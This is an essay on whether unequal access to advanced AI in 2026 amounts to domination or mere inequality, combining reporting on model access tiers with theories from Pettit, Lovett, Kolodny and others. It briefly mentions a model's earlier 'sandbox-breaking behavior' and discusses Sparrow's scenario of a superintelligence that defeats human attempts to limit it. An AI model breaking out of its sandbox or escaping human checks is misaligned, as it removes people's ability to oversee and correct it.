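# Whether unequal access to transformative AI leads to domination or only to inequality

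## Who has access to advanced AI, and what the question asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. No existing system has done so, but a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, already decide who may use the strongest systems. If transformative AI arrives the same way, some people, firms and states will control far more capable machines than everyone else. The question is whether that would only leave them better off, as unequal access to earlier technologies often did, or would also give them power over the rest that the rest could not check or escape.

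Inequality is a difference in what people have or can do, whether or not one has power over another. A person is dominated when someone else has power over them that they can neither check nor escape without undue hardship, even if that power is never used. Philosophers dispute parts of this definition, including what counts as a check. A farmer who owns a tractor and a neighbour who ploughs with an ox are unequal. If the farmer with the tractor also owns the only well in the valley, he dominates his neighbour as well. Even if he always lets her draw water, she depends on his permission and will hesitate to oppose him.

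The difference between inequality and domination affects what anyone should do about advanced AI. If people get too little of the technology or the wealth it creates, a government can tax the gains and pay for subscriptions or hand out cash. But money may not reduce domination. A grant makes the farmer without a well richer, but she still has to ask for water unless the grant is large enough to dig her own well and there is water under her land.

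A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Training a model sets the values of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell use of the model over the internet. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power can download, run and adapt it. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that this is mostly what "open source" means in AI. The training data and methods usually stay private.

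### Use, control and ownership

"Access" to an AI system can mean using it, controlling it, or owning a share of its returns, and different people can hold each. Users get work out of the system on whatever terms its controller sets. The controller decides who uses it, for what, and when that use ends. Those who own a share of its returns receive part of the money it earns.

Customers can use an advanced AI model without controlling it, as with Claude Fable 5.2, which the American developer Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. They pay $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, a token being a short piece of text. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic screens requests with classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to exploit a software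 flaw, and most biology research tasks. An older, less capable model answers the blocked requests. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with the previous version, so customers can now do more with the model, but they have no more control over it than before because Anthropic can tighten the filter again.

Ownership is separate from both use and control. By late June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for stock-market listings, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. After a listing, a pensioner who has never used a chatbot could receive a small share of the returns through a fund, but would have almost no say over the model. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines controls its copy but owns no part of the developer's business.

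Much of the evidence on the spread of AI is only about use. Subscriber counts and download figures are good evidence of how many people get useful work from AI systems, but they provide little evidence about who could stop those systems.

### Availability, quality and quantity

The use of AI can also differ in several ways, and *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of them. The paper is about AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with considerable autonomy by planning and then carrying out many steps in other software. It distinguishes between the availability of agents, their quality, and the number that one person or organisation can run.

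Availability has two layers. Structural availability depends on whether anyone offers the agent to a given person, whether the law permits it and whether the infrastructure to run it exists. Accessibility depends on whether the person can in practice use what is offered, given its price, its language and the skill it demands. OpenAI limited the June 2026 preview of its GPT-5.6 models to a select group of US-based partners, at the US government's request. A company in Nairobi could not get access even with ample money and skilled engineers, which is a failure of structural availability. Sharp and colleagues caution that access to a model is not enough to have a working agent, which also needs people who know how to deploy it and software that connects the model to tools.

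Quality covers an agent's core intelligence, speed, reliability, ability to use outside tools, and disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. These can vary separately, as OpenAI's prices in November 2026 show. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that the cheaper of two new models, Sol, scored within half a point of the more expensive one, Astra, on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost. But speed was still expensive, since a mode that generates text up to 4.5 times faster came with Sol only for subscribers paying $200 a month, and individuals had to pay $500 to get it on both models.

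Access to AI can also differ in quantity. The Chinese company Alibaba sells its Qwen4-Max model only by subscription. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* describes four plans, from 39 to 312 yuan a month. More expensive plans let a customer run more agents at once, with a limit of six to eight on the top plan. More agents can try several approaches to a problem in parallel, and a group of weaker agents sometimes beats a single stronger one. The gain depends on the agents differing from one another. Sharp and colleagues note that near-identical agents increasingly repeat each other's output, and the returns to adding more can fall sharply.

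Sharp and colleagues give two reasons why unequal access to advanced AI should matter more than unequal access to computers did. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and agents compete with each other directly. My neighbour's faster laptop doesn't harm me, but a landlord's better negotiating agent may cost the tenant money every month.

Sharp and colleagues' definition of agentic inequality refers to "disparities in power and outcomes", so it covers both domination and inequality. A firm could have many excellent agents and still lose them all if its supplier closed its account. Sharp and colleagues note that customers who reach a model through its developer's servers may have little control over updates and rely on access that the provider controls, and that people with fewer alternatives are more exposed when a service fails. But they treat this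 dependence as a reason that availability, quality and quantity matter more, not as a fourth dimension. That is a reasonable choice for studying inequality. But dependence largely determines whether a difference amounts to domination, so measuring the other three dimensions cannot settle that question.

### The levels of access in late 2026

The most capable models are probably ones that only their developers' staff can use. Evidence for this is necessarily thin. The best of it comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from METR's report of 5 November, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about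 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after the report, so one of the three models may now be a product.

Outsiders can hardly check what AI companies have internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, so the public learned more than it usually does. The evidence about OpenAI comes from journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relays that reporting, describes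 the unreleased models at both companies as far more capable than the public ones. It also mentions a proposal to offer such systems only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications, which would give customers some of the results but never the full model.

The next tier down consists of models for vetted partners, of which Claude Mythos 5.2 is the current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model. Fable carries the strict safeguards and is open to all users. An organisation that wants Mythos must apply to one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or for the life sciences, although business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos through a separate Anthropic product that scans code for flaws. A vetted hospital or bank therefore differs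 from an ordinary subscriber in what Anthropic permits it to use, not in the capability of the underlying model.

Most people use "frontier AI" to mean paid public models. These include Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI released the two GPT models on 17 November to subscribers on several paid plans and to software developers. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives Astra's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charges for Fable, and Sol's as a quarter of that. Capability at this level is getting cheaper. OpenAI claims that the new Astra outscores September's version on a test of professional work for less than a third of the cost. Some developers also offer free use, on terms that can change suddenly. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek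 ran short of chips and data centres in November. From the 16th, it capped the length of free users' conversations and their daily use, while the computing power went to paying customers.

The leading open-weight model at the start of December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. On one index, open-weight models have mostly matched closed ones two to six months later, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service from 23 October until it published the weights on 4 November. Anyone can download the weights, but the file is about 1.56 terabytes and running the model requires a server with about eight specialised Nvidia cards, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). Very large commercial operators also need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

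Still, the holder of a downloaded copy can, unlike a subscriber, keep the data in-house, retrain the model for a local purpose and go on running it if the developer changes its mind. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) cites the example of Singapore's SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages built from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, though the newspaper is Chinese state media and has an interest in promoting Chinese models. The holder controls only that copy, however, and it falls behind as newer models come out. In August Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its top model at the time. Three months later it released Qwen4-Max by subscription only and announced no plan to publish its weights.

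Governments have begun to take an interest in this level too. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal that would require companies to get official approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. It also describes an American order that restricts DeepSeek as a supplier to federal civilian agencies.

Finally, many people have no usable access at all because they lack money, a connection, the skill to use an agent, or a service in their language. *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, an essay from the newsletter AI Governance for All, tries to measure the part that money plays. It borrows a United Nations target for broadband, under which a service is affordable if it costs at most 2% of a country's average income per head, and applies it to ChatGPT subscriptions from about late 2025. The $200-a-month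 plan failed the test in every country, and in Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti a year's subscription cost more than the average annual income. The essay also finds that the $20-a-month plan passed in only "a handful" of rich countries. That looks too pessimistic, because the rule requires an average income of $12,000 a year and dozens of countries exceed that. The essay doesn't count free versions or open-weight models, so it is better evidence about who can afford the best systems than about who has no access at all.

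### Who stands in the relation

Domination is a relation, so anyone making a claim about it has to name the parties. In most of the cases above, they are developers and their customers. They can also be governments and citizens, since governments may come to use agents in administration and policing, and may design public services on the assumption that everyone has an agent to deal with them. They can also be stronger and weaker states. Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments might allow only "export versions" of agents to leave the country, with weaker planning or less autonomy than the domestic product.

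A party can control others' use of AI and also be controlled itself. Anthropic controls what its customers may do, but in June 2026 it disabled its two most capable models for every user after a US export control order, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). A foreign customer of an American developer is therefore exposed to the power of both the company and the US government.

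The weaker parties also have different defences. A customer can change supplier far more easily than a citizen can change country. Citizens of a democracy can vote against their own government, but they have no vote in a foreign company or government. Unequal access to AI may therefore amount to domination in one of these relations and only to inequality in another.

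## When an advantage in power counts as domination

Philosophers agree that a slaveholder dominates the people he enslaves and that a tyrant dominates his subjects, but they disagree about what makes these extreme cases domination. Their disagreement affects how they judge milder cases, such as an AI developer that can close a customer's account at will. The developer has some power over the customer, but whether it dominates the customer depends on which theory of domination is right.

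### The benevolent master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, gives the most influential account of domination. He draws on the republicanism of ancient Rome, where a free person was someone without a master, or *dominus*. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he describes a Roman image of a slave whose master is gentle and easily fooled. The slave does almost whatever he likes, but the Romans still counted him as unfree because he had a master who could stop him.

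In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere with that choice more or less at will. An agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time. On Pettit's account he still dominates her, since she speaks only with his permission.

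Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares this view with two older ones. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it blocks what they want to do. On that view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Isaiah Berlin avoided this result by requiring every option to be open, including those a person doesn't want to take. Pettit adds that no one else may have the power to close those options whenever they like, because a person who takes an open option still depends on the will of anyone who could have closed it.

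Pettit doesn't regard every such power as a serious wrong. He considers domination clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and obtaining material resources. These can change with technology, so if people come to need an AI agent to find work or deal with the government, using one could become a basic liberty too. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for whether people are secure enough in these liberties. They should be able to look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to their power. This doesn't require complete protection, since the prospect of public disapproval is sometimes enough to restrain a rich person.

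The good intentions of the powerful do not pass this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that republicans of Pettit's school deny that self-restraint reduces domination at all, because the person who restrains himself can stop. A developer's promise to treat its customers fairly would therefore not reduce domination unless someone else could hold the developer to it. Customers are surely better off with a trustworthy supplier than with a vindictive one, and Pettit can agree, because he treats the probability of interference as a separate concern from being under someone's power. A kind master is less likely to interfere, but his subjects are still under his power.

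### Dependence, imbalance and arbitrary power

An account of domination should also be able to compare cases weaker than slavery, since few people have as much power over anyone as a slaveholder has. Under Lovett's definition in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. The definition's three conditions, dependence, an imbalance of power, and arbitrariness, all come in degrees, so domination does too.

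The more a person would lose by leaving a relationship, the more she depends on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a worker who could easily find an equally good job probably depends on her employer too little for him to dominate her. A business that has built its software around one AI model is more dependent on it if switching would take a year than if it would take an afternoon, though the losses from switching are hard to measure.

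The imbalance is the difference between what each side can do to the other. A supplier with a million customers loses almost nothing by dropping one of them, while a supplier with a single large customer may have more to lose than the customer does. Some philosophers doubt that imbalance and dependence are separate conditions, because control of a resource that others can get nowhere else both gives the controller power over them and makes it hard for them to leave. That seems right about AI suppliers, whose power over customers would come mostly from the lack of a good substitute.

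Lovett regards power as arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. Rules can cover more or fewer of a powerful person's decisions, and courts can enforce them quickly or after years. Even a bad rule can make power less arbitrary. If a new law lets a man put his neighbour in the stocks but forbids him to whip her, he no longer decides alone what to do to her.

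Lovett's rules don't have to be fair or democratic. He imagines a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them, since the rules will favour it anyway. In his early work he thought this would reduce domination. He even allowed that apartheid might have ceased to be domination if its officials had strictly followed explicit rules, although it would still have been oppressive. Critics reply that the excluded group remains at the mercy of those who write the laws.

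Arnold and Harris (2017), in *What is arbitrary power?*, set out three accounts of what makes power arbitrary. Lovett thinks power is arbitrary when nothing constrains it. Pettit argues in later work that it is arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it. His earlier view, which Arnold and Harris defend, is that power is arbitrary when nothing forces it to serve those people's interests. If a company writes its own terms of service and faithfully keeps to them, its power could still be arbitrary on the second and third accounts, though not on the first.

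By any of these standards, inequality and domination can each occur without the other. The table below describes two hypothetical translation firms that both rely on AI agents from the only seller. No court would help a firm that lost access to the agents.

| | Neither firm dominates the other | One firm dominates the other |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both run equally good agents on machines of their own. | Both use the same agents and earn the same, but one owns the servers and can shut the other out at will. |
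| Unequal | One runs much better agents and earns more, but each has its own machines. | One runs much better agents and rents weaker ones to the other, which it can withdraw at will. |

In the lower-left case, giving the worse-off firm money or better software could remove the whole difference between the two firms. In the upper-right case, the firms have the same income and tools, but one could put the other out of business at any time.

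### Unused power, unequal status and structures

Some philosophers think Pettit's account condemns people who have done nothing wrong. Marilyn Friedman points out that a caregiver could easily harm the person in her care, and that a naturally persuasive man could talk gullible people out of their savings. She would count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination. Ian Shapiro gives the example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) reports Shapiro's conclusion that an unused capacity creates only the potential for domination.

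Victims often prevent interference by giving in, so a definition of domination that requires interference would exclude them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a woman who avoids her husband's violence through flattery would no longer count as dominated, which seems wrong. It also describes a middle position, on which domination requires that someone has used the power at some time, perhaps against other people in a similar position. For example, a boss may never have fired or threatened a particular worker, but if she has watched him fire others she will do as she is told. The bully's white classmates clearly have less to fear than his black classmates, but that is a difference in how likely he is to attack them, and Pettit already accepts that people should worry more as the likelihood rises.

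Dorothea Gädeke, a political philosopher, thinks both sides overlook the source of the power. She imagines a mugger with a gun in a park. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, he seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, domination becomes hard to distinguish from interference. To avoid this dilemma, Gädeke distinguishes an opportunistic capacity to interfere from a robust one. The mugger's capacity is opportunistic because it comes from a chance meeting. A husband in a traditional marriage has a robust capacity, because law and custom make his wife economically dependent on him and let him use force against her without being punished. In her view, only robust capacities give rise to domination, which marks some people as having a lower status than others.

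An escaped slave who robs an elderly slaveholder has more power than his victim for the moment, but the surrounding society still treats him as property and would punish him severely if it caught him. It is hard to believe that he dominates the slaveholder in any politically important sense. Pettit nevertheless maintains that a mugger can dominate his victim, even if only briefly. This dispute matters little in most AI cases, because a developer's control over its models rests on property law, contracts and the ownership of data centres, all of which last. It would matter if a criminal stole a powerful model and used it for a week.

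A more radical view is that people can be dominated even when no one dominates them. In the nineteenth century, American writers historians now call labour republicans argued that workers were unfree even before they took a job. A few people owned the land and tools, so a worker could not earn a living "without giving himself a boss, or master", as a labour journal put it in 1886. He could refuse any particular employer, but not all of them. The political theorist William Clare Roberts finds a related idea in Karl Marx, whom he reads as arguing that markets dominate everyone who takes part in them, including owners, because a producer who makes what he thinks best instead of what is most profitable will go out of business. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit's school replies that laws and markets make domination possible but that only agents dominate.

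The reply keeps the concept clear, since a complaint about domination is a complaint about someone's power. But it seems to miss what the labour republicans noticed. If every business needed an AI supplier to survive and had five to choose from, it could leave any one of them, and perhaps none would dominate it, but it would still have to accept terms from one of the five. Pettit partly answers this by saying that people can hold the state responsible for failing to correct an unjust arrangement even when nobody is to blame for creating it.

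### The objection that domination is everywhere

If the power to interfere with someone counts as domination even when it is unused, almost everyone may dominate almost everyone else, since any strong adult could injure a weaker one. Keith Dowding, a political scientist, adds that for any person, some group of others could always stop her from doing what she wants if they joined forces. If that counts as domination, nobody could avoid it, and treating it as an injustice would be pointless.

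Pettit's defenders first reply that having the power to interfere takes more than being physically able to do it. A strong man who would go to prison for assaulting his neighbours cannot, in the relevant sense, attack them at will. By this standard, laws against domestic violence reduce domination even though they make no one physically weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal to count power as domination only if it is strong enough for coercion, which lets one person replace another's will with his own by making refusal worse for the other person than obedience.

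On Lovett's account, whether a group dominates someone depends on whether it is a latent team, meaning that its members have already solved the problem of coordinating or are about to. Students could drive their professor out of the lecture hall if they all rose at once, but in an ordinary class no student has reason to expect the rest to follow, so on this account the class does not dominate the professor. The people in an expensive restaurant do dominate a homeless man who walks in to use the toilet, because each diner can count on the others and the staff to help remove him, even though they have never discussed him.

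These replies deal with the most far-fetched examples, but they leave the boundary vague. Reasonable people will disagree about how heavy a penalty must be, or how ready a group must be to act. Some vagueness is acceptable if domination comes in degrees, but then we must accept that slight domination is common and that only the stronger forms justify much concern.

### Kolodny's alternative

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that republicans have misidentified the problem. He thinks people have a claim against being placed below another person in a social hierarchy, and that this explains what is wrong with slavery and caste better than exposure to another's will does. This summary follows Pettit, who is replying to Kolodny and has an interest in finding weaknesses in his view.

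Kolodny holds that one person can be inferior to another because the other has power over her, has more power over third parties than she does, or gets more regard from other people for no good reason. Such a difference becomes subordination only when it enters into the relationship, because the stronger person uses or endorses the power or because the weaker one submits to it. It is objectionable only when nothing tempers it. Tempering factors include the inequality being brief, confined to one part of life, or easy to escape.

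Kolodny also argues that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated, because others could always join together to interfere with them. He argues that democracy doesn't solve this problem, since a people strong enough to control its government would itself have unchecked power over every citizen.

Pettit answers that Kolodny conflates an existing agent's ability to interfere with someone with the possibility that an agent with this ability will come into existence. Pettit counts only the first as domination and treats the second as a risk that people should take as seriously as its probability warrants. He compares the democratic public to drivers on a road. Drivers together prevent collisions by keeping to the rules, because each expects the others to do so, but they cannot attack cyclists together because they have no shared plan for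 it. Similarly, elections and protests let citizens restrain a government without enabling them to persecute an individual.

Pettit's distinction between a risk of domination and actual domination is useful for AI. Suppose three rival developers could jointly cut off a small country but have no agreement to do so and no reason to expect one another's support. The country faces a risk of domination. If one government can order all three to stop serving the country, it is already under that government's power, even if the order never comes. The distinction is less useful for the democratic public. A majority that has learned to coordinate in elections may find it fairly easy to coordinate against a minority, and Pettit's answer depends on constitutional arrangements that prevent this.

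Pettit also discusses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. He argues that if subordination is the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by regretting his power and treating Nora well, or Nora could solve it by defying him, without any change in the law. Kolodny does want the state to protect spouses and employees. But Pettit is right that goodwill can do more to solve the problem on Kolodny's account than on his own, which is a weakness in Kolodny's account if the worry is that the powerful might change their minds.

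Kolodny and Pettit also disagree about organisations. Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a collective body, so on his account a state cannot subordinate a citizen, although the officials who make its decisions can. Presumably a company could not subordinate a customer either. Pettit thinks states and companies can both dominate people. Most people will meet powerful AI through companies and governments whose leaders they never deal with, so Pettit's account is easier to apply to AI.

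### Four test cases

Suppose a woman's neighbour has much better AI agents than she does, and they find him cheaper insurance and get his complaints answered first. For Pettit and Lovett this is only inequality, because he has no power over her choices and she can ignore him. His agents might also book the last clinic appointment before hers can, but this is no more domination than taking the last seat in a café. If his agents could empty her bank account or deceive her into ruinous bargains, and neither the police nor her own agents could stop them, Pettit would say that the neighbour dominates her even if he never does these things. Friedman would say so only once he tried. Kolodny could object even if the neighbour had no direct power over her, because she may rank as his inferior if his agents give him far more influence over the town council than she has and he flaunts it.

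The accounts disagree most about a sole supplier who is always generous. Suppose one company provides the only AI system able to run a region's hospitals. It charges little and has never refused anyone, but it could end the service at any time without giving a reason. The company is a commercial version of the benevolent master, and Pettit and Lovett would both call this domination. Friedman would not, since the company has neither interfered nor tried to. Shapiro would see the potential for domination. Gädeke would note that the company's power is robust because property law protects it, but she would also ask whether that power gives patients or hospital staff a lower standing in society. Kolodny would look for a person at the top, and he might find no subordination if the owner never took advantage of her position and nobody fawned on her.

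Even Pettit's verdict on the generous supplier needs some defence, because a company that ends a service is only withholding a benefit, which is not obviously interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Tom O'Shea has raised this problem for republicans generally, since sick people can be at the mercy of someone who might simply fail to help them. The best answer for the hospitals is that they can already treat patients with this system, and withdrawal would remove that option. This answer is weaker for people who never had access. They may have a strong complaint about inequality, but on a strict reading of Pettit's definition the company has taken nothing from them.

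If the supplier may refuse service only on published grounds and must give a year's notice, and a court can order it to restore an account, Lovett would say that domination has fallen sharply, whoever wrote the rules. On Pettit's later view, it also matters whether the hospitals and their patients have any control over the rules. Arnold and Harris would add that the rules must make the company serve the interests of the hospitals and patients. All of them could agree that much depends on who can change the rules. If the company can amend its own terms next month, the rules hardly constrain it. If only a legislature can amend them, the company has lost most of its arbitrary power and the legislature has gained some. Whether that is an improvement depends on who controls the legislature.

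In the last case, neither side has more power. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without law. Whoever draws first can kill the other. Schmidt argues that they dominate each other, since each has an uncontrolled power to interfere with the other. Lovett once held that domination requires unequal power, but by 2022 he had dropped this condition in light of Schmidt's arguments.

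Equal power lets the gunslingers hold each other in check only if the victim of an attack can still strike back, which a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't do. This limits a reply that MacRae describes in *Does domination require unequal power?*, that two parties with the same power to interfere can restrain each other with credible threats of retaliation. Two states with equally good AI would have a real, though dangerous, check on each other if both could retaliate after any attack. But if each could disable the other's power grid and military networks in one blow, their equality would protect neither of them.

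MacRae accepts that the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will but denies that this is domination, because he takes the complaint of domination to be about unequal status. Gädeke's emphasis on status suggests the same conclusion. Part of this dispute is about which relations to call domination. Under either usage, equal access to dangerous technology does not by itself make people safe from one another.

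### When the master is a machine

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that a machine could dominate people just as a person or an organisation can, and that making it benevolent wouldn't prevent this. He argues against the idea that the main problem with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, is to ensure that it is friendly. He cites Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

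He applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. Those who worry about superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power. If so, only its own wishes would keep it from interfering in people's lives. People would then be like the slave with the gentle master, and would have good reason to humour the superintelligence in case its attitude changed.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly superintelligence merely because it consulted them and carried out their wishes. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can contest its use and stop it when they remain unconvinced. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government but not a superintelligence. Sparrow grants that people might keep their freedom if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm anyone, but he doubts that anyone could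 impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Permanently fixed motives would also be dangerous if they rested on a mistaken idea of human interests. He concludes that a concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

The argument depends on the machine being an agent with something like a will. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) discusses work by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate. They also suggest that automated government could reduce domination by leaving less to officials' discretion, provided that the algorithms do not simply transmit their creators' will. The claim that algorithms have no will is plausible for a program that scores loan applications, but much less so for a system that pursues its own goals across many situations. Pettit describes an agent as a system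 that reliably brings about some effect as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of the world, and a superintelligence could fit that description.

The people who control AI could dominate others through it even if no AI ever became an agent. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, finds this kind of domination in AI systems already used in health care and public administration. In her account, the people who develop and deploy a system make the important decisions. The opacity of the software makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, and wider social structures leave the people affected with little means of challenging the result.

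The remedies for these two kinds of domination can conflict. Courts and voters may be able to restrain a company that controls AI, but Sparrow assumes a superintelligence they could not restrain. Making an AI perfectly obedient would remove the danger that it becomes a master itself, but it would also give whoever commands the AI a more reliable tool and remove any chance of the AI refusing an order to use force against other people.

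## The case that AI will bring inequality of a familiar kind

People who control a powerful AI gain from it only as fast as they can put it to use, and some researchers think doing so will take decades. They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did. Firms, hospitals and governments would adopt it slowly and unevenly. Some would gain far more than others, but competitors, courts and voters would have time to respond. The result would be inequality, perhaps severe, of a kind societies have seen before.

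### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. AI could therefore be transformative and still be normal in their sense. They reject the idea that AI will determine its own future, and see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

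They divide the progress of a technology into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Individuals and organisations then decide to adopt the products, and over a longer period the technology diffuses as more people use it and institutions reorganise around it. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a more capable model shortens few of the steps between training and everyday use. A better model for reading medical scans might take a few months to train, but someone must then connect it to hospital records, regulators must approve it, radiologists must learn when to trust it, and the hospital must decide who is liable for its mistakes.

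The economic historian Paul David found that American manufacturers got little extra productivity from electricity for about forty years after the first power stations opened in the 1880s. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the building as it was. The big gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

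Narayanan and Kapoor's (2025) thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so people outside the laboratory have many chances to shape the outcome. They add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about jobs and safety, so applying their argument to domination takes a further step. If a developer gains little until banks, hospitals and ministries adopt its model, each of them can refuse, bargain or wait for a rival's product. Legislatures can also watch the effects while those are still small. The developer may become enormously rich, but others could check its power at every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm, and they name inequality as an example because it has followed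 earlier technologies in capitalist societies.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think that some proposed remedies would do more harm than the problems they address. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that restricting what companies may release can cut the public off from useful tools in order to stop a few criminals. They prefer resilience, meaning many defences spread across society, to a single point of control. People worried about domination have an extra reason to take this argument seriously, because whoever runs a single point of control also decides who gets access.

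Their evidence that AI is spreading slowly is mixed. They point out that we can learn little about how people use chatbots from the number who have access to them. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The low initial use supports slow diffusion, but the later rise suggests that one supplier could change how a vast number of people use AI through a single product decision. That fits poorly with the view that power is spread among those who deploy AI.

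Their critics mostly attack the timescale. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be able to do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not remove bottlenecks outside the system. A drug trial, for instance, would still take as long as the disease takes to respond. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself, and Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" something like that breaks the pattern. This exception deserves more weight than a footnote, because Anthropic's staff already report large gains from AI in their own research, although these are only informal estimates.

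### Adopting and adapting AI

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. It distinguishes between adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the technology by building frontier models. Only a handful of companies can afford to advance the technology, which requires chips, data centres, world-class researchers and billions of dollars. Adopting and adapting cost far less, and the World Bank expects adaptation to bring most developing countries the largest benefits.

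Adaptation matters because imported AI systems often fit local conditions badly. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Where a system suits its users, they can gain considerably without owning a frontier model. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. Kenya's judiciary uses AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators.

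The World Bank also argues that the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were not always those that invented them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the same argument about great powers. According to a summary of his book on the blog (Roughly) Daily, the United States stayed ahead of Japan by spreading new technology through ordinary work more quickly and widely, which requires many people with the right training. If Ding is right, a country that leads in research could still fall behind economically if another country trains more engineers to use the results.

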